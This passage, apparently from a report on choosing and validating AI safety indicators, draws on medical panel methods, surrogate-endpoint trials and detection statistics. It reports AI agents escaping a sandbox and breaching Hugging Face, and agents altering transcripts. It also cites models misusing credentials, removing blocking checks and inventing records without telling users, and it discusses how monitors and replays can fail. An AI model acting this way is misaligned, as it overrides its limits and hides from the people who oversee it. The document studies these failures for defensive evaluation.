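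The invented company can do the same. Suppose nine panellists rate how well the benchmark would reveal that the screen had started to miss known request types, and their ratings are 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The result is uncertain even though the median of 7 suggests approval, because three people gave low ratings and five gave high ones. In the discussion, the panel may find that the low raters assumed nobody would ever update the benchmark, while the high raters assumed monthly updates. The panel can then rate the two versions separately.

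A weakness of the rule for disagreement is that it depends on exactly where the boundaries fall. In an example from Fitch and colleagues, six members of a panel of twelve gave ratings from 1 to 3 and the other six gave ratings from 6 to 8. For a panel of that size, the rule requires at least four ratings of 3 or less and at least four of 7 or more. Only two of the upper six ratings were 7 or more, so the panel did not meet the rule for disagreement even though it was evenly split.

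A newer rule uses the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. The panel disagrees if that distance is greater than

2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the range's midpoint from 5)

For the panel of twelve, the percentiles are 2.3 and 6.0, a gap of 3.7. Their midpoint is 4.15, which is 0.85 from 5, so the threshold is 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.85 ≈ 3.63. Since the gap is slightly larger than the threshold, the panel counts as disagreeing under the newer rule. The rule also works for a panel of any size.

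### How far panels agree

Panel members' ratings tend to converge. McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996) found in *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* that agreement increased between the two rounds. Most classifications stayed the same, but a significant number moved from equivocal to definite. Individual members were slightly inconsistent in their scoring, while the panel as a whole was very consistent. This is reassuring about the panel's combined scores, but people who have spent two days together may agree for reasons unrelated to whether they are right.

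A harder test is whether a different panel would have reached the same result. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) ran three panels in parallel in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*. Fitch and colleagues report that the study did this for two procedures, with experts assigned to panels at random and every panel given the same scenarios. The three panels agreed well on when coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, was appropriate, and extremely well on when it was necessary. Fitch and colleagues call the agreement on hysterectomy, the removal of the womb, "less than adequate", though no worse than that of other methods. They suspect the results differed because the evidence was much stronger for the heart procedure.

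*The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) reviews research on the method's use for surgical procedures and reaches the favourable conclusion stated in its title. Shekelle co-wrote the review, so it isn't an entirely independent judgement.

Some evidence also suggests that panels get the answer right. In 1984 a panel rated an operation that clears the main artery in the neck, when only one randomised trial of it existed. Over the next 14 years, six more trials reported results, which confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none. Those scenarios made up only about 30 percent of the operations that surgeons performed, so most of the panel's practical advice remained untested.

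The choice of panellists affects the ratings. Fitch and colleagues report that doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest, followed by doctors in related specialities and then general practitioners. A panel of the engineers who built the company's screen might likewise give high ratings to indicators on which the screen does well. The panel should therefore include reviewers, security testers and at least a few people from outside the company.

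Even a well-chosen panel will have less evidence about AI safety indicators than gynaecologists had about hysterectomy. If Fitch and colleagues' explanation is correct, the company should expect a second panel to give noticeably different ratings. It should therefore treat the first panel's ratings as provisional and an "uncertain" rating as a reason to collect evidence.

Each panellist gives only 25 ratings per round, because the company has five indicators and five failure modes. By comparison, the panels in *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* rated 2,894 scenarios, though researchers needed only 259 of them to classify 1,020 real operations. An indicator "covers" a failure mode if the median rating is at least 7 without disagreement. Panellists leave cost out of their ratings, as the physicians did, because it is considered at the next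 stage.

### Choosing indicators as a set

The panel has one more task, which is to decide how much each failure mode matters. There is a precedent in HSE's guide, which lets a site give more weight to its most critical controls. In its illustration, one installation counts staff competence three times and its system of written permits for dangerous jobs twice. The company's panellists each divide 100 points among the five failure modes according to how likely each one is and how much harm it could do if nobody noticed. The company averages the results and divides by 100, so the weights add up to 1:

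| Failure mode | Weight |
|---|---|
| Screen misses known request types after an update | 0.35 |
| Screen misses new kinds of request | 0.25 |
| A product route bypasses the screen | 0.20 |
| Flagged cases wait too long | 0.15 |
| Banned users return | 0.05 |

The weighted coverage of a set of indicators is the total weight of the failure modes that at least one indicator in the set covers. Each failure mode counts once, even if several indicators cover it. With C(S) for the coverage of a set S, the marginal gain from adding an indicator x is

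C(S with x added) − C(S)

The next table gives the panel's verdicts on the five candidates and each candidate's cost in arbitrary units. These figures, like the weights, are invented.

| Indicator | Failure modes covered | Coverage alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' time to first success | Known types, new kinds | 0.60 | 6 |
| Block rate on planted tests | Known types, bypassed routes | 0.55 | 5 |
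| Score on a fixed benchmark | Known types | 0.35 | 1 |
| Time from flag to action | Slow review | 0.15 | 1 |
| Rate of return after bans | Returning users | 0.05 | 2 |

In the panel, outside testing counts as covering known request types because skilled testers would try those first. If the screen had stopped catching such requests, the testers would succeed within minutes.

Tracking every indicator would cost 15 units, and the company has a budget of 12. The obvious method is to rank the indicators by how much each covers on its own and buy from the top. This selects outside testers and planted tests, which together cost 11, and the benchmark, which uses the last unit. The set covers 0.80. The benchmark covers 0.35 on its own, but its marginal gain is zero because the other two indicators already cover known request types.

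A more economical method is to keep choosing the indicator with the highest marginal gain per unit of cost. The company first picks the benchmark, which adds 0.35 per unit, and then time to action, which adds 0.15. With known request types already covered, outside testers would add 0.25 for 6 units, or about 0.042 per unit, and planted tests would add 0.20 for 5 units, or 0.040. The company picks the outside testers, which brings its spending to 8 units. It can no longer afford planted tests, so it adds the return rate and has 2 units left. Coverage is again 0.80, but this time the bypassed routes are uncovered.

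Five indicators give 2⁵ = 32 possible sets, few enough to check them all in a spreadsheet. The best set that fits the budget is planted tests, outside testers and time to action. It costs exactly 12 and covers 0.95, missing only the users who return after a ban. Time to action ranks fourth by coverage alone, but it belongs in the best set because no other indicator covers slow review.

The 0.95 means 95 percent of the weight on the company's own list. It excludes failures that nobody thought of. Returning users still need an occasional check, perhaps in the annual audit.

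### What greedy selection guarantees

Checking every set soon becomes impractical, because twenty candidates have more than a million possible sets and thirty have more than a billion. The usual shortcut is greedy selection, which adds the indicator with the largest marginal gain, updates the gains, and repeats until the budget is spent.

Greedy selection works well because coverage has diminishing returns. An indicator adds at least as much coverage to a small set as to a larger set that contains the small one. Leskovec (2017) illustrates this with sensors in a network. A new sensor helps a lot when there are only two others, but very little when there are four, because those four have probably detected the problem first.

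When all the indicators cost the same, greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible coverage, as Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978. Suppose the company can afford k indicators, and the best k would cover a weight of V. Adding all of those k to the set chosen so far would bring its coverage to at least V. Because returns diminish, their individual gains must add up to at least the gap between the current coverage and V, so at least one of them closes 1/k of the gap or more. The greedy choice closes at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the gap, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of V, which is always less than V/e. With three indicators, the remaining gap is at most (2/3)³ of V, or about 30 percent, so greedy selection covers at least 70 percent of what the best three would.

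Leskovec points out that the guarantee fails when indicators differ in cost. Suppose the budget is 10 units, and one indicator covers 0.10 and costs all 10 units, while ten others each cover a different 0.09 and cost 1 unit each. Greedy selection that ignores cost buys the first indicator and stops at 0.10, although the other ten would have covered 0.90. Choosing by gain per unit of cost solves that case but can fail just as badly in another. If one indicator covers 0.02 for 0.1 units and a second covers the other 0.98 for 10 units, this method buys the first because it covers more per unit, and the company can't afford the second with the 9.9 units left.

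Leskovec and colleagues faced this problem in 2007 when deciding where to put sensors in a network, for example to detect contaminated water before many people drank it. Their algorithm, CELF, runs both versions of greedy selection and keeps the better result, as the Stanford course notes *Outbreak Detection in Networks* explain. Krause and Guestrin showed in 2005 that the better of the two always achieves at least half of the equal-cost guarantee, or about 32 percent of the best possible.

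CELF also saves time by exploiting diminishing returns. A sensor's gain never increases as the set grows, so its gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now. If the sensor at the top of the list still ranks first after the program recalculates its gain, the program doesn't need to recalculate the others.

The 32 percent guarantee is for the worst case, and results are often much better. At the invented company, greedy selection that ignores cost picks outside testers (a gain of 0.60), planted tests (0.20) and time to action (0.15). These three are the best set, so CELF would have found it. With five candidates, the company may as well check all 32 sets and be certain.

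### Varying the weights

The weights are guesses, though a calculation to two decimal places makes them look like measurements. Nobody knows that a bypassed route deserves a weight of 0.20 rather than 0.10 or 0.30. The company can't improve the guesses much, but it can vary them and check whether it would still choose the same indicators.

In this case only three sets are serious contenders. All of them include time to action and at least one indicator that covers known request types, so they differ only in what they miss:

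- Planted tests, outside testers and time to action miss returning users.
- Planted tests, time to action and the return rate miss new kinds of request.
- Outside testers, time to action and the return rate miss bypassed routes.

The best set is therefore the one that misses the failure mode with the smallest weight. The company's choice stands as long as returning users weigh less than new kinds of request and less than bypassed routes. The choice would change only if the weight of returning users rose from 0.05 to more than 0.17, assuming the other four weights shrank in proportion. Whether the panel gives known request types a weight of 0.35 or 0.25 makes no difference to the decision.

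The company can also allow for indicators that sometimes miss failures they cover. Suppose each indicator reveals such failures only 80 percent of the time, and that different indicators miss them independently. Known request types are covered by two indicators, so at least one reveals a failure there 96 percent of the time. The chosen set's coverage falls to about 0.82, which is still higher than the 0.71 for the next best set within budget.

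The choice is more sensitive to costs, because the set uses the entire budget. If outside testers cost 7 units instead of 6, the company can't afford this set, and the best one it can afford covers 0.80. With a budget of 14, it could add the return rate and cover all five failure modes.

The best set also depends on the panel's verdicts on coverage. If the outside testers turned out not to cover known request types, the chosen set would lose no coverage, because planted tests cover them too. But if staff sent the planted tests only through the main app, the tests would no longer reveal a bypassed route, and the chosen set would cover 0.75. The set of outside testers, time to action and the return rate would then be better, covering 0.80 for 3 units less.

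## Testing whether an indicator tracks real safety

The invented company chose planted tests, outside testers and time to action because nine panellists thought these indicators would reveal the failures that matter, but it had hardly any data to support their ratings. In the 1980s, heart specialists had better reasons than the panel for a similar belief about an indicator, yet a trial showed that the drugs they chose on that basis were killing patients.

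Medical researchers call this kind of indicator a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about, often survival. A trial that measures survival may need thousands of patients and many years, while one that measures blood pressure can finish in months. An operator that tracks its block rate because it can't count attacks is making the same substitution.

### The arrhythmia trial

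After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly than patients with few. By the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats very well, and they prescribed them expecting fewer patients to die.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that expectation. Doctors first gave each patient drugs openly to find one that removed at least 80 percent of the extra beats. Only patients who responded this well entered the main part of the trial. The researchers then randomly assigned them to stay on their drug or take a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

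*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
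| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3 percent of the patients on a drug died, against 3.5 percent of those on placebo. The trial stopped using both drugs early.

The main trial admitted only patients who had already had a good result on the surrogate, the count of extra heartbeats. The most likely explanation for the deaths is that the drugs suppressed harmless extra beats but sometimes set off a fatal rhythm in a damaged heart, an effect that counting extra beats could not reveal.

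Without the placebo group, doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs for years. People who have had a heart attack sometimes die suddenly anyway, so a doctor whose patient died on flecainide could reasonably have blamed the disease.

### Prentice's criterion

Two years before those results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice had set out what a surrogate must do, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). His criterion is that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, this means

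P(S | Z) = P(S) if and only if P(T | Z) = P(T)

In words, the treatment makes no difference to the surrogate exactly when it makes no difference to the outcome. Researchers usually check this through four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
2. The treatment changes the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
3. The surrogate is related to the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

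The fourth condition, the most demanding, is that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome shows up in the surrogate. Two patients with the same number of extra heartbeats should then have the same chance of dying, whichever treatment they had.

Correlation is only the third condition, and a surrogate can satisfy it while pointing the wrong way. Take an invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group:

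| Group | Deaths among patients with few extra beats | Deaths among patients with many | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20 of 500 (4%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| Drug | 90 of 900 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |

In both groups, patients with few extra beats die less often, so the surrogate does correlate with survival. The drug also improves the surrogate, raising the number of patients with few extra beats from 500 to 900. But it raises the number of deaths from 80 to 110. The fourth condition fails because, among patients with few extra beats, 4 percent die on placebo and 10 percent die on the drug.

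A single trial can refute the fourth condition much more easily than it can establish it. If researchers find no difference between the groups at the same level of the surrogate, the trial may just have been too small to detect one. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because some patients with few extra beats on the drug would have had many without it, so they may have been sicker to begin with than the placebo patients they are compared with.

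### Validation across many trials

A stronger method uses many trials of the same kind of treatment. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) worked it out in *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments*. For each trial i, researchers calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the true outcome, βᵢ. Both numbers come from comparing whole randomised groups, which avoids the unfair comparison. The researchers then fit a line through the trials:

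βᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁αᵢ + error

If the points lie close to the line, a new treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome well. R², the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for, measures how close the points are to the line.

This approach has worked in colon cancer. Sargent, Wieand and colleagues (2005) pooled 18 trials with 20,898 patients to test whether disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, could stand in for overall survival. The treatments' effects on the two measures had a correlation of 0.92 across the trials. In 23 of 25 comparisons, both measures led to the same conclusion about whether a treatment worked. Sargent and colleagues concluded that similar trials could use disease-free survival at three years instead of overall survival at five.

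That result applies to treatments like those in the 18 trials. A new drug that prevented relapses but damaged the heart could lie far from the line, and nobody would know until patients started dying.

### What carries over to AI

In AI terms, the treatment is a change to a safety measure, the surrogate is the indicator, and the outcome is the harm that still gets through. For the invented company, Prentice's fourth condition would mean that two versions of the screen with the same block rate on planted tests let through the same amount of dangerous help. The condition fails if engineers tuned one version on the planted tests, because its block rate would rise without much change in how it handles real requests. The company should therefore check how engineers improved an indicator before accepting the improvement as evidence of greater safety.

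The method of many trials carries over much less well because it requires data on outcomes. Suppose the company updates its screen ten times in a year and records how each update changes the block rate. To fit a line, it would also need to know how each update changed the number of people who got real help with a weapon, and nearly all of those changes would be zero or unknown. The company also lacks a placebo group, since it can't leave some users unscreened to see what they do.

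The company could try the method on a more common harm. If its screen also covered fraud, it could count complaints from victims and banks. If changes in the block rate on planted fraud requests tracked changes in those complaints over a dozen updates, the company would have decent evidence that planted tests work for fraud. That would be better than no outcome data, but only weak evidence that the tests work for weapons, because people who want a weapon may be fewer, more careful and more willing to spend weeks on the attempt.

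For the rarest harms, operators have to rely on four substitutes for outcome data: planted tests, replays of recorded incidents, simulations built from real conversations, and comparisons of test scores with behaviour in deployment.

### Planted tests

The company knows the right answer to every planted test, so it can calculate the screen's recall on those tests, which is the share of harmful requests the screen catches. It can't do this for real requests.

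Whether the two figures agree depends on the mix of requests. Suppose the screen catches 98 percent of plainly worded dangerous requests and 60 percent of disguised ones. If nine in ten planted tests use plain wording, the block rate is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 ≈ 0.94

If only four in ten real requests use plain wording, the screen's recall on real requests is

0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.60 ≈ 0.75

The company would wrongly think it had met its target of 90 percent. As with the product routes, reporting each kind separately fixes this.

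Reviewers can check whether planted dangerous requests are realistic by reading them mixed with real ones, without labels, and trying to tell them apart. However, most of the real requests on file are there because the screen caught them, so planted requests that match them will resemble those the screen already handles well. Real requests that came from outside reports are fewer but much more useful for this check.

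The company should also check that the block rate falls when the screen gets worse. Engineers can copy the screen, weaken the copy and run the planted requests through it outside the live system. If they stop the copy from recognising a category of request and its block rate hardly changes, the planted requests don't cover that category.

For agents, better imitations may come from misbehaviour that models have already shown. OpenAI's auditor agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. The company uses such failures to test whether its safeguards would still detect and contain them. A failure produced by a model is a more convincing test than one an engineer imagined. However, an auditor that keeps changing the task until something goes wrong may arrive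 at situations that ordinary users never create.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

Operators can also run a recorded incident through their current monitors to see whether it would have raised an alarm. The best-known example uses an incident from July 2026. While OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack software, AI agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

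According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on July 19, eight days after the breach, and the company connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI already had monitors that look for misbehaving models, but it wasn't running them on the evaluations where the incident began, so the incident didn't test whether monitoring works (Henry, 2026, in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

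OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident and described the new system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It tested the system by replaying the recorded activity. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident.

The result is encouraging, because thirty hours would have been plenty of time to stop the agents. But the figures come from the company itself, and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that nobody has published an independent validation of them.

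The replay also tested an incident that OpenAI had studied closely for months. During that investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour involved. If the replay used the improved monitor, it was almost bound to succeed, and its success is weak evidence that the monitor would catch an incident that unfolds differently. A fairer test would freeze the monitor and then replay incidents that its engineers had never seen. Few companies have enough serious incidents on record to do this well, but they could hold back some milder ones for testing.

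Replaying one incident also doesn't show how often the monitor raises false alarms. A monitor that raised an alarm every half hour, whatever the agents were doing, would have passed this test too. The operator therefore needs to run the same monitor on ordinary days and count the alarms. According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms prevent it from running round-the-clock alerts on every kind of work. OpenAI's account gives no detection rates.

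The records may be imperfect. Henry cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the agents had altered a small share of the transcripts it examined. METR described the changes as minor but couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

Even a perfect replay would show only what monitors do when they are running, so OpenAI needs separate evidence about coverage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, which is specific enough to test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the version in use until July 21 and found gaps that let some activity escape review. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these gaps.

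Staff also have to understand an alert and act on it. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed that an agent had internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what that finding meant, and the evaluations resumed. A replay that ends when the alert goes out can't reveal this kind of failure.

### A live detection in September

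A live incident tests the staff as well as the software. In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. According to Diario TI, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

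This is better evidence than the replay because nobody had arranged the incident or tuned the monitors to it. But it is still one case, and a company may never learn of the escapes its monitors miss. Suppose models escape ten times in a year and the monitors catch three. If the company learns of escapes only through its monitors, its detection rate appears to be 100 percent. If outsiders report two of the other seven, the apparent rate falls to 60 percent, which is still twice the true rate of 30 percent.

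A record of successful detections means little unless the company can also learn about the failures. In July it learned of one because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. If an agent escaped and did nothing an outsider would notice, the company might never count the escape.

### Simulation from real conversations

In a replay, the agents' actions are fixed, whereas a simulation lets a new model act differently. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has different models continue them from the same point. If an agent needs tools, a separate language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the files and a record of what the tools returned the first time. The agent can then take a different path and still get a plausible response.

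Every model starts from the same conversations, so a difference between two models can't come from a change in users or tasks. The conversations also contain the odd, half-finished requests that real people make and engineers rarely think to invent.

OpenAI says the simulated tools sometimes respond inconsistently, and a model that detects this may identify the conversation as a test and behave differently. Simulated conversations also provide limited evidence about persistent users. If the tested model refuses a request, the user might have rephrased it and tried again, but the record contains only their reaction to the original model.

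Simulation reveals little about very rare harms. If 100 of the invented company's 10 million monthly conversations include a dangerous request, a random sample of 100,000 contains one on average. Although the company would learn a lot about how an update affects ordinary users, it would learn almost nothing about the update's effect on the people the screen is meant to stop.

A developer can make better use of old conversations by running the current screen and the updated one over a full month of them and having reviewers read only the conversations where the results differ. These will include any requests that the current screen catches and the updated one misses, but not requests that both miss.

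### Comparing test scores with behaviour in use

The closest substitute for the cancer researchers' method is to score several models or versions in tests and see whether the scores predict how they behave in use. OpenAI has done this for whether models respect warnings, and found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production, though some behaved differently in the two settings.

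A test can rank versions of a safety measure correctly and still misstate how well each one works. Suppose three versions of the invented company's screen catch 80, 90 and 95 percent of the requests in a test, but 60, 70 and 75 percent of a comparable set of real ones. The two sets of results are perfectly correlated, so the company could safely use the test to choose between versions. It could not use the test to support its claim of 90 percent, because even the best version catches only 75 percent of the real requests. Most safety claims are about how well a measure works, so a correlation alone does not validate a test as evidence for them.

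This comparison also needs behaviour that is common enough to measure in production and visible to the monitors. Respecting warnings probably qualifies, but helping someone with a pathogen does not, so the operator has to assume that what holds for common, mild failures also holds for rare, severe ones. The arrhythmia trial gives reason to be careful with that assumption, because the extra beats were common and mild while the fatal rhythms were rare and severe.

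### What safety benchmarks measure

Benchmarks are the cheapest indicator available to most developers, who often cite the scores as evidence of safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most give little reason to connect their scores with real-world harm.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test only for known risks with prepared prompts, and two test for unanticipated failures. Only 38 percent base their definitions on an established framework, so two benchmarks that both claim to measure "harm" may be measuring different things. In 68 percent of the benchmarks, the model gets one message and gives one answer, so they can't test what happens when a user spreads a request over many messages.

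About 79 percent of the benchmarks in the review grade each answer mainly or entirely as pass or fail. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those justify the distinction. The review weights obscure and well-known benchmarks equally, so these figures describe what researchers publish better than what developers rely on.

The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, shows how a simple score can mislead. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, and with the frequency of each kind of request in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column applies their formula to a million queries:

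| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million queries | Requests not refused per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

The paper reports about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures don't follow from its own formula. Correcting them changes which category comes first but doesn't affect the argument. Refusal rates between 81 and 98 percent look fairly similar, but the number of requests answered differs by a factor of about 800.

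Even the corrected numbers measure exposure and leave out severity. Eleven bad answers to people who are thinking of hurting themselves could easily matter more than 9,000 explicit stories. The calculation also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark requests, which is what an operator would want to test.

Refusal rates have other faults that weighting cannot fix. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent but be useless. The rate also counts a refusal as a success even if the user rephrases the question and gets the answer a minute later, and it counts an answer as a failure even if that answer is vague, wrong or available in any library. The operator wants to know whether the answers made someone better able to do harm, and a skilled person has to read them to judge that.

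### Grading the three chosen indicators

The table below rates how good the evidence for each of the invented company's three indicators could become if the company took care. "Strong" means that the company can observe nearly everything its claim is about. "Moderate" means that it observes imitations of real cases and has checked them against some real ones. "Weak" means that it relies on a few cases, or on imitations that nobody can check.

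Time to action gets the best grade for evidence because the claim is about time, and the company's own software records when each flag arrives and when a reviewer decides. These records are strong evidence only for that claim, not for the quality of the decisions. But of the three indicators, time to action covers the concern the panel considers least important, with a weight of 0.15.

Outside testers try to do what the company fears, so their results are persuasive when they succeed. But a team that fails for 20 hours may have been unlucky or unskilled. The company can check for this by giving the same testers a weakened copy of the screen, which they should get past much sooner.

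| Indicator | Best evidence the company could have | What stays uncertain | Grade for its own claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block rate on planted tests | Results for each route and kind of request; a lower rate on a weakened screen; imitations that reviewers can't tell from cases reported by outsiders | Whether real requests that nobody reported look the same | Moderate |
| Outside testers' time to first success | Similar times from several independent teams; much shorter times on a weakened screen | Whether real attackers are more skilled or more patient than the testers | Weak |
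| Time from flag to action | Complete records of every flagged case, with planted tests to confirm that flags reach the queue | Whether the decisions are right | Strong |

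## Deciding how much data an indicator needs and when it should raise an alarm

Suppose the invented company's planted tests resemble real requests as closely as possible. The company sends 50 of them one month, and the screen misses three. It sends another 50 the next month, and the screen misses six. The screen may have got worse, or the difference may be due to chance. Even with realistic tests, 50 a month is too few to tell.

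Real requests are even harder to learn from. The dangerous ones are so rare that a very accurate screen still flags mostly harmless conversations.

### Why nearly every flag is wrong

Besides its recall, the screen has a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. The chance that a flagged conversation is harmful depends on both of these and on the base rate, which is the share of all conversations that are harmful.

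Let 100 of the company's 10 million monthly conversations be harmful attempts, a number the company itself doesn't know. The screen has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. In an average month, this gives:

- Caught: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Missed: 100 − 95 = 5
- Wrongly flagged: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

The screen flags about 10,095 conversations, of which 95 are harmful, so a reviewer will find about one harmful conversation in every hundred flags.

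This screen is reasonably good. If one conversation in a hundred were harmful, it would flag 104,900 conversations, and 91 percent of those flags would be correct. At the company's base rate, even perfect recall would raise the harmful share of flags only to 0.99 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent would raise it to 8.7 percent, so engineers who want more reliable flags should reduce false positives.

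The base rate also affects the reviewers. If they recognise all 95 harmful conversations but wrongly judge 1 percent of the 10,000 harmless flags to be dangerous, they would ban 100 innocent users, more than half of everyone they ban. This is a good reason to add the missing claim about reviewers' decisions.

### What a clean audit rules out

To find out what the screen misses, reviewers could read a random sample of the conversations it passed. Say they read 100,000 and find nothing harmful. If a share p of all passed conversations were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be

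(1 − p)ⁿ

If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a sample with no events would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read about operations with a complication rate of zero, provided there were more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a death rate above 5 percent.

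For the company, the upper bound is 3 in 100,000. The screen passes nearly 10 million conversations a month, so by this bound it could be missing up to about 300 a month, though the true number is 5.

The audit could miss even a complete failure of the screen. If the screen were switched off, all 100 harmful conversations would get through, but a sample of 100,000 would still contain none of them in about 37 percent of months.

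To bring the bound down to 10 misses a month, by the rule of three, reviewers would have to read 3 million conversations and find no harmful ones. The exact figure is closer to 2.6 million, because the sample would be a large share of all the conversations. The bound also holds only if reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they recognised only half, the bound from the original audit would double to 600.

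Reviewers would find more by reading the conversations that came closest to triggering the screen. But the result would apply only to such conversations, and the cleverest requests may not be among them.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule also becomes awkward once something goes wrong. If the reviewers had found one harmful conversation in their sample, the bound would be about 4.7/n, or 474 misses a month, and each further case needs a different numerator.

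The same paper warns against combining several such bounds. Suppose a request has to get past two filters that fail independently, and each has stopped all 1,000 of its test requests. The bound on each filter's failure rate is 0.3 percent. Multiplying the two bounds gives 9 in a million, but this assumes that both filters fail at their upper bounds. If every failure rate was equally plausible before the tests, the 95 percent bound for the pair is about 4 in a million.

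*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects more broadly that using upper bounds to be cautious can backfire when they feed into later decisions. For example, the company may want to replace its screen with a new one whose clean audit covered only 10,000 conversations. The bound for the new screen is 3,000 misses a month, against 300 for the old one. The new screen looks ten times worse because the company has tested it less, and a manager who compared bounds would keep rejecting new screens for that reason.

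The paper's remedy is to start from a prior, a statement of how likely each possible rate seemed before the data came in, based on everything already known. Even a prior meant to assume no knowledge involves a choice, since two standard versions turn the same clean audit into estimates of about 100 and about 50 misses a month. The paper's advice is good for a surgeon, who can draw on records of similar operations, but a prior for requests about weapons would be mostly guesswork. The company should therefore probably report the bound as well and say which figure it used for each decision.

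### Estimating how many people try

The company also wants to know how many harmful attempts there are. The flag rate overstates this, since there are 10,095 flags but only 100 attempts. Screening tests for disease have the same problem, and *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) provides a correction.

The correction uses specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Flags come from harmful conversations that the screen catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong:

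flag rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the company's figures, this is

(0.0010095 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.999 − 1) ≈ 0.00001

which is 100 attempts in 10 million conversations, as it should be.

Unfortunately, the answer depends on knowing the specificity almost perfectly. If the company believed that it was 99.91 percent instead of 99.9, the same flag rate would give

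(0.0010095 + 0.9991 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.9991 − 1) ≈ 0.000115

or about 1,150 attempts, more than eleven times the true number. If it believed that the specificity was 99.89 percent, the formula would give about minus 950 attempts. The negative answer is the less harmful of the two, because anyone can see that it is wrong.

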